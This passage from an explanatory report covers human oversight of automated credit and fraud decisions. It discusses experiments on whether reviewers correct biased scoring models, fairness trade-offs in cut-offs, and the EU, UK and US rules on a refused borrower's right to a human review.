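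The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest built a later model partly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. If so, the model could have continued underwriters' habits after they lost their discretion. Earnest must now train any underwriters who use their judgement, check their decisions every year and keep records for at least four years. It must also have controls to ensure that overrides don't break fair-lending law.

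### Whether people correct a biased model

In these cases, reviewers may have made a neutral score less fair. The EU's AI Act relies on reviewers having the opposite effect, since it requires human oversight partly to protect people's fundamental rights. In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight has this effect, recruiting 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

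First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, then received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" ones added gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

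The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. They were split at random into thirds. One third worked alone, one saw the fair model's grades and one saw the generic model's. Those with the generic model knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done the sums or how much she had repaid.

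Working alone, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias didn't shrink. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one, despite the warning.

Participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model put one applicant two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was distrust of the model, not automation bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model. A model can therefore make decisions more discriminatory even when the people overseeing it ignore much of its advice.

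This is good evidence that a reviewer who only rechecks the model's data is a weak safeguard against bias. It is weaker evidence about an underwriter who can ask for documents, because the participants saw only the facts that the model used. They also earned a few euros, faced no penalty for discriminating and chose between two people, whereas a lender applies a cut-off to each applicant separately. Thirteen of them took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. Participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

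Later findings come mostly from hiring and are mixed. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports that recruiters followed the AI much more closely than people did in the European experiment. By contrast, NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, found that recruiters' candidate lists were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. An underwriter can't search for more applicants, so the closest equivalent in lending is to look for more information about the current applicant.

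### Looking for a less discriminatory cut-off

If the lender can't rely on reviewers to correct unequal results, it has to look at the model and the cut-off. Suppose the example lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 700 score 605, 200 score 545 and 100 score 525. In group B, 400 score 605, 300 score 545 and 300 score 525. With a cut-off of 565, the lender approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B.

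It should first check that the scores mean the same thing in both groups. If group B's applicants at 545 default at a rate of 8% instead of the predicted 18%, the lender is turning away profitable customers, and correcting their scores will help both sides. The harder case is when the scores are right. The lender can then compare alternatives, such as these, on past applications:

| Option | Expected profit | Group A approved | Group B approved |
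|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, cut-off of 565 | $482,000 | 70% | 40% |
| Current model, cut-off of 545 for everyone | $236,000 | 90% | 70% |
| One variable replaced, cut-off of 565 | $476,000 | 69% | 48% |

Lowering the cut-off costs half the profit, so the lender has a good reason to refuse. Replacing a variable costs about 1% of the profit and raises group B's approvals by eight points. The OCC described this kind of substitution in 1997, when it asked whether a comparably predictive variable would give a less discriminatory result. It didn't say how much predictive power or profit a bank had to give up.

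Until 2017, Earnest's student-loan model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The Attorney General said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The variable was a natural candidate for replacement because a college's average adds little information about a particular graduate whose income and debts the lender already knows.

A cut-off deserves closer scrutiny when the lender has set it above break-even. If the lender refuses everyone below 585 to meet a loss target, lowering the cut-off to 565 would add about $163 of profit for each extra applicant approved. The lender then needs 585 only to meet the target, so it should be able to defend the target.

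### Equal approvals or equal errors

The lender could close the gap completely by using a cut-off of 545 for group B alone:

| | Group A, cut-off 565 | Group B, cut-off 565 | Group B, cut-off 545 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Good borrowers refused | 25% | 54% | 25% |
| Future defaulters approved | 22% | 7% | 41% |
| Default rate among those approved | 2.7% | 2.7% | 9.3% |

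With one cut-off, approved borrowers carry the same risk in both groups, but a good borrower in group B is about twice as likely to be turned away. Separate cut-offs give good borrowers the same chance of approval in both groups, but group B's approved borrowers default more than three times as often, which harms them as well as the lender.

No choice of cut-offs can equalise both approval rates and error rates across two groups, unless the groups default equally often or the model fails to separate good borrowers from bad. About 9% of group A and 16% of group B would default. If the lender approved 75% of good borrowers and 22% of future defaulters in both groups, it would approve 70% of group A but only 66% of group B, because group B has more future defaulters.

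The reason to equalise good borrowers' chances of approval across groups is that someone who would repay shouldn't suffer because others in her group would not, while a single cut-off is meant to give two people with the same risk the same answer. Better data reduces the conflict between these aims, because a lender that can identify the good borrowers among applicants scoring 545 needs to refuse fewer of them.

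Under American law, setting a lower cut-off for one race is disparate treatment, even if the lender means well, unless it is part of a *special purpose credit programme*, which ECOA allows for some disadvantaged groups. The Justice Department described a card bank that had set up a programme in 1999 to help Hispanic applicants without considering its effect on everyone else. The OCC judged it a flawed but good-faith attempt, and the Department took no action of its own.

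### American rules on disparate impact

Federal regulators have now largely abandoned disparate impact in lending. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, rules and enforcement. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements ECOA, issued a final rule stating that ECOA does not authorise liability for disparate impact. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is effective from 21 July 2026.

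The Bureau argues that it is clarifying what the statute requires. According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the Bureau points out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every discrimination law. ECOA's wording somewhat supports the Bureau's reading, since it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics and doesn't mention effects.

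Opponents answer that the meaning was settled long ago. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points to 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the Bureau under three earlier administrations. The old regulation, first published in 1977, said Congress had intended an effects test. This is a strong argument about the law's history, but a court that puts the text first may not find it decisive. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

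The rule also adds prohibitions and conditions for special purpose credit programmes, so a lender has less room to set a lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group. It doesn't change state law or the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Massachusetts brought claims against Earnest under its own consumer protection statute, although it relied partly on ECOA to show what was unlawful.

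Disparate treatment remains illegal, so the examiners' comparison of overrides is still relevant, but enforcement may be harder to predict. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says that the OCC has deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is hard to find because loan officers rarely record that they refused someone because of race. The Deposit Guaranty case alleged intentional discrimination but relied on statistics and files, so a regulator that insists on direct evidence might not bring it today.

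## The customer's right to a human review

An applicant who scores 558 against a cut-off of 565 gets an automatic refusal. Whether she can make the lender put a person on her file depends on where she lives, what kind of credit she wanted, and how much of the decision the system made. The position in December 2026 is:

| Where | What a refused borrower can demand |
|---|---|
| EU, any loan that a system decided alone | An explanation, a person's intervention, and a chance to give her side and contest the result |
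| EU, consumer credit, where national law is in place | An explanation and a review, even if staff took part in the first decision |
| UK, if nobody was meaningfully involved | Information, a person's intervention, and a chance to give her side and contest the result |
| US | The specific reasons and the correction of errors in her credit file, but no general right to a review |

### Decisions that a system makes alone

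The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under its Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* sets out three exceptions. A firm may automate the whole decision if that is necessary for a contract with the customer, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law allows it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

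According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the customer never invokes it. A lender with no valid exception therefore breaks the law with its first automatic refusal.

Lenders have an interest in using the contract exception, but whether full automation is "necessary" is debatable. A lender could hire underwriters to read every file, so full automation is arguably just cheaper. The lender can answer that only full automation lets it offer a decision within minutes.

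### When the score is the decision

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

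Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind the ruling. The first relied on the German court's report that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that the customer would otherwise lose her protection. Her right to learn the logic of an automated decision would not have applied to the bureau, and a bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that having bank staff in the process didn't help, since they followed the score almost every time. That reading of the result is fair, but the Court took the facts from the German court and did not examine how staff handled a file. A bank whose underwriters ask low-scoring applicants for payslips and approve a third of them would have a good argument that it makes its own decisions.

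### What the explanation must contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The CJEU (2025) ruled on her right to an explanation, which, according to the Court's press release, must enable the customer "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

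Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the standard as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles rather than disclosure of the algorithm. A firm might meet it by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, but sending her a formula would not be enough. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

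A useful explanation for the applicant who scored 558 might say that she needed 565, that her debts of €9,000 counted against her, and that she would have scored 568 with debts of €6,000. If she owes only €6,000, she now knows what to challenge. The lender should get the 568 by running the changed application through its model. The methods that fraud teams use to explain scores measure how much each feature contributed, not how the score would change with different inputs. In a model built from decision trees, removing a feature's contribution may not give the score that a real change would produce.

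### The new right for consumer borrowers

A lender can avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, and the customer may then have no right to a review. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, closes most of this gap for consumer loans. Its Article 18 applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it would also cover the applicant at 655 in the opening example, whose file an underwriter read.

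The borrower can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give the lender her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. These rights should also help someone who gets a smaller loan than she asked for, because they aren't limited to refusals. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay, mention the automated processing, and explain how to contest the result. Where relevant, it must also refer her to debt advice.

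The directive restricts what a reviewer can do. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer can't reverse a refusal out of sympathy alone. The assessment can't use health data or other special categories of data, and social networks don't count as an external source. A borrower who missed payments during an illness would therefore do better to send payslips showing that she is back at work than a letter from her doctor. If the lender later decides that its assessment was faulty, it can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information.

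The right also covers very small debts. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the directive drops the old €200 minimum, raises the maximum to €100,000, and covers some interest-free and instalment credit. It still excludes mortgages, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). If a provider earns €2 on a €60 purchase paid in instalments, a €30 review costs 15 times its profit, so such firms will be tempted to make reviews as brief as possible.

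### Which countries have the right in force

Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 states that were late. Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Commission gave 16 of them, including France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, two months to finish or risk being taken to court. These 16 had not reported complete national laws, though some may have had parts in place.

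| Country | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Parliament passed the law in May, and it took effect on 20 November |
| Ireland | One of the 16, but its regulations have applied since 20 November |
| Spain | Missed the November date without passing its law |
| Portugal | No draft law known in the autumn |

The Austrian entry comes from Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026), which adds that states generally can't depart from the directive even in the consumer's favour. Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain missed the date.

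The delay matters to borrowers because a directive generally takes effect through national law. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo*, an opinion article on the Portuguese delay, points out that a customer can't invoke the directive directly against a private lender. Courts can only interpret existing national law in line with it. The GDPR applies directly, so a borrower in Lisbon can still rely on Article 22, but only if her lender's decision was fully automated.

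### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed Article 22, a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would settle the argument about the word "necessary" in lenders' favour.

An early Council compromise dropped the proposal's changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the preamble to a later draft stated that people have the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing.

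The member states announced their common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions no change to Article 22 in its summary of the position, and reports that negotiations will begin only once Parliament has agreed its own. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a law, the existing Article 22 applies.

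### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

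These duties were due to apply in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported a plan to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. The AI part of the reform was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not give a refused borrower the right to a human review. It requires that someone be able to override the system, but not that anyone read the borrower's file. A lender might comply by having overseers who sample decisions and can suspend the model. The borrower's claim to a review still rests on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

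The fraud exception depends on what the system is for. If a lender also uses its fraud score to decide how much to lend to honest applicants, it will struggle to argue that the system only detects fraud.

### Blocked payments and closed accounts

A customer whose payment is blocked has weaker rights than one who is refused a loan. Article 22 covers fraud systems, but only if the decision affects the customer significantly. A card block that an analyst lifts within minutes probably doesn't meet that test, while losing an account and the wages paid into it almost certainly does. Many cases in between are unclear, such as a four-day hold on a house deposit.

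European payment law gives customers some help in every case, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will review the decision. A firm that blocks a card must tell the customer why and unblock it once those reasons no longer apply. If the firm refuses a payment order, it must, where possible, explain why and how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. It can withhold its reasons if disclosing them would compromise security or break another law, such as the ban on warning a suspected money launderer.

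The SCHUFA ruling may also affect firms that share fraud warnings. If banks refuse an account in almost all cases where a shared database lists the applicant, then by the same reasoning the listing may itself be the decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation from whoever runs the database. No court has yet extended the ruling to these databases.

### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law from February 2026. Firms may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must give the customer information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

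These rights apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the firm reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. She must weigh and interpret that recommendation, consider all the available data, and take other factors into account. An underwriter who can see only a score and two buttons can't meet this standard, however conscientious she is. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts, but they can take it into account.

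### American reasons, and California's definition

American law focuses on telling applicants why they were refused. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. She can also dispute errors in her credit file, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application if the file is corrected.

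The reasons must come from the stage of the process that caused the refusal:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low | Factors in the score |
| The score passed, but an underwriter refused | Factors that the underwriter judged |
| The score fell in a referral band, and an underwriter refused | Both |

Suppose an applicant scores 720 and an underwriter refuses her because he can't verify her income. A system that prints the four weakest items in her score would give her the wrong reasons. The lender therefore has to record the stage at which she was refused, and the underwriter's reason code has to be specific enough to put in a letter.

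California's rules go further, and their requirements for automated decisions take effect in January 2027. These requirements apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business need not offer customers an opt-out from automated decisions if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

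Lending decisions are covered in principle, but the underlying privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy or the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Most of what a bank holds on a loan applicant falls under one of these federal laws, so the definition will influence lenders mainly as a model of what real review involves.

### A reviewer who agrees 99.8% of the time

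A high rate of agreement with the model doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping refusals. Suppose she handles 1,000 refusals and reverses two, so she agrees with the model 99.8% of the time. If only two of the files contained proof that the refusal was wrong, she found both. If 30 did, she upheld 28 refusals that she should have reversed.

The rate can also hide the figure that mattered in SCHUFA, which was how often a low score led to a refusal. Here are three lenders whose staff review all 10,000 applicants and depart from the score 20 times, an agreement rate of 99.8% at each:

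| Lender | Applicants with low scores | Low scorers approved | Share of low scorers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

At lender C, all 20 departures were refusals of people with good scores. A court could easily find that A and C refuse low scorers "in almost all cases", but not B. Even at A, the 98% might result from careful review of applicants who really were poor risks.

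A high override rate doesn't prove that human reviewers are considering each case, because a reviewer could reverse one refusal in ten at random. If the law treated a particular rate as enough proof, firms would set it as a quota.

A firm therefore needs other evidence, and under the GDPR it is the firm that must be able to demonstrate compliance. The most informative facts are these:

| Fact | Suggests real review | Suggests a rubber stamp |
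|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can approve the loan herself | She can only recommend, or needs a manager for every reversal |
| Information | She sees the documents and can ask for more | She sees the score and a summary |
| Time | Hard files take much longer than easy ones | Every file takes about a minute |
| Reasons | Her notes mention facts particular to the case | Her notes repeat the model's reasons |
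| Response to evidence | Refusals with proof of an error get reversed | Proof makes no difference |
| Consequences | Nobody is penalised for a sound reversal | Reversals hurt her performance rating |

Whether a reviewer has enough time is simple to check. An underwriter who closes 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, too little to read three months of bank statements. How she responds to evidence is the most convincing test because it compares what she did with what the file called for. Real files with proven errors may be rare, so planted cases with known errors can be added.

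The new directive makes this hard case less important for consumer loans, since the borrower can demand a review no matter how well the first reviewer did her job. The case still matters for mortgages, closed accounts, and customers in the UK.

### What the firm has to build

A right to review is difficult to fit into a process designed around a referral band. The lender set that band to cover the scores where a review pays for itself, but a customer with any score can ask for one, and the lender can't refuse on the grounds that the review will lose money.

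The specimen override rule also needs changing, because it lets nobody approve an applicant below 545. At least one senior reviewer needs the authority to do so when a customer asks for a review. A workable procedure for the lender might be:

1. The refusal notice gives the main reasons, states that a system took part, and links to a review request. It goes out with the decision.
2. The customer can add documents and a statement, and can speak to someone if she prefers.
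3. A reviewer who had no part in the refusal reads the customer's material before looking at the score.
4. The reviewer corrects any wrong data and scores the application again. If it still fails, she considers facts that the score leaves out.
5. She can approve the loan at any score, with a second opinion for large amounts.
6. Her reply states what she considered, what she changed and why she reached her decision.
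7. The lender records the case separately from ordinary overrides. If the cause was a fault in the data or model, it looks for other customers with the same problem.

The GDPR normally gives a firm one month to respond to a request. That may be acceptable for a loan decision but is too long for someone whose rent payment is blocked, so a fraud team needs a response target measured in hours.

Staffing depends on how many refused applicants request a review. The lender with 10,000 applicants a month refuses 3,470 of them. If 3% request a review and each review takes 45 minutes, the work takes about 78 hours a month. If a clearer notice raises the share to 10%, it takes 260 hours, or nearly two full-time reviewers. A lender that makes the request link hard to find avoids most of that cost, so a regulator who sees very few requests should check the notice first.

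### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to algorithms too much or override them badly. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting the blame for the systems' mistakes onto reviewers. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

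Much of the evidence on lending supports the first objection. The banking and personnel professionals in the European experiment didn't remove a model's bias, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. The second objection describes a real incentive, since a firm may be able to avoid Article 22 by adding a hurried reviewer, and the customer would then lose the right to a proper review.

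One reply is that these failures come from bad conditions, which firms can improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The trade credit experiment supports this, because lenders improved on the model where they had information it lacked. But Green could accept all four conditions and still ask each firm to prove that its reviewers meet them.

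A better reply to Green's objection is that a customer's appeal differs from routine oversight. A reviewer who checks every file has to find the few mistakes unaided, whereas a customer who appeals directs the reviewer to her own case and may bring the missing document, which is the kind of evidence that justifies an override. The objection is therefore strong against rules that require a person to review every decision, but much weaker against a right to contest one.

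An appeal does little for people who don't know that something went wrong. In the earlier example, a change in credit bureau data led the lender to wrongly refuse 80 applicants in a month. If 5% of them had asked for a review, four would have had a chance of correction. The other 76 would have depended on the lender to find the fault itself, which is the institutional duty that Green wants to put first.
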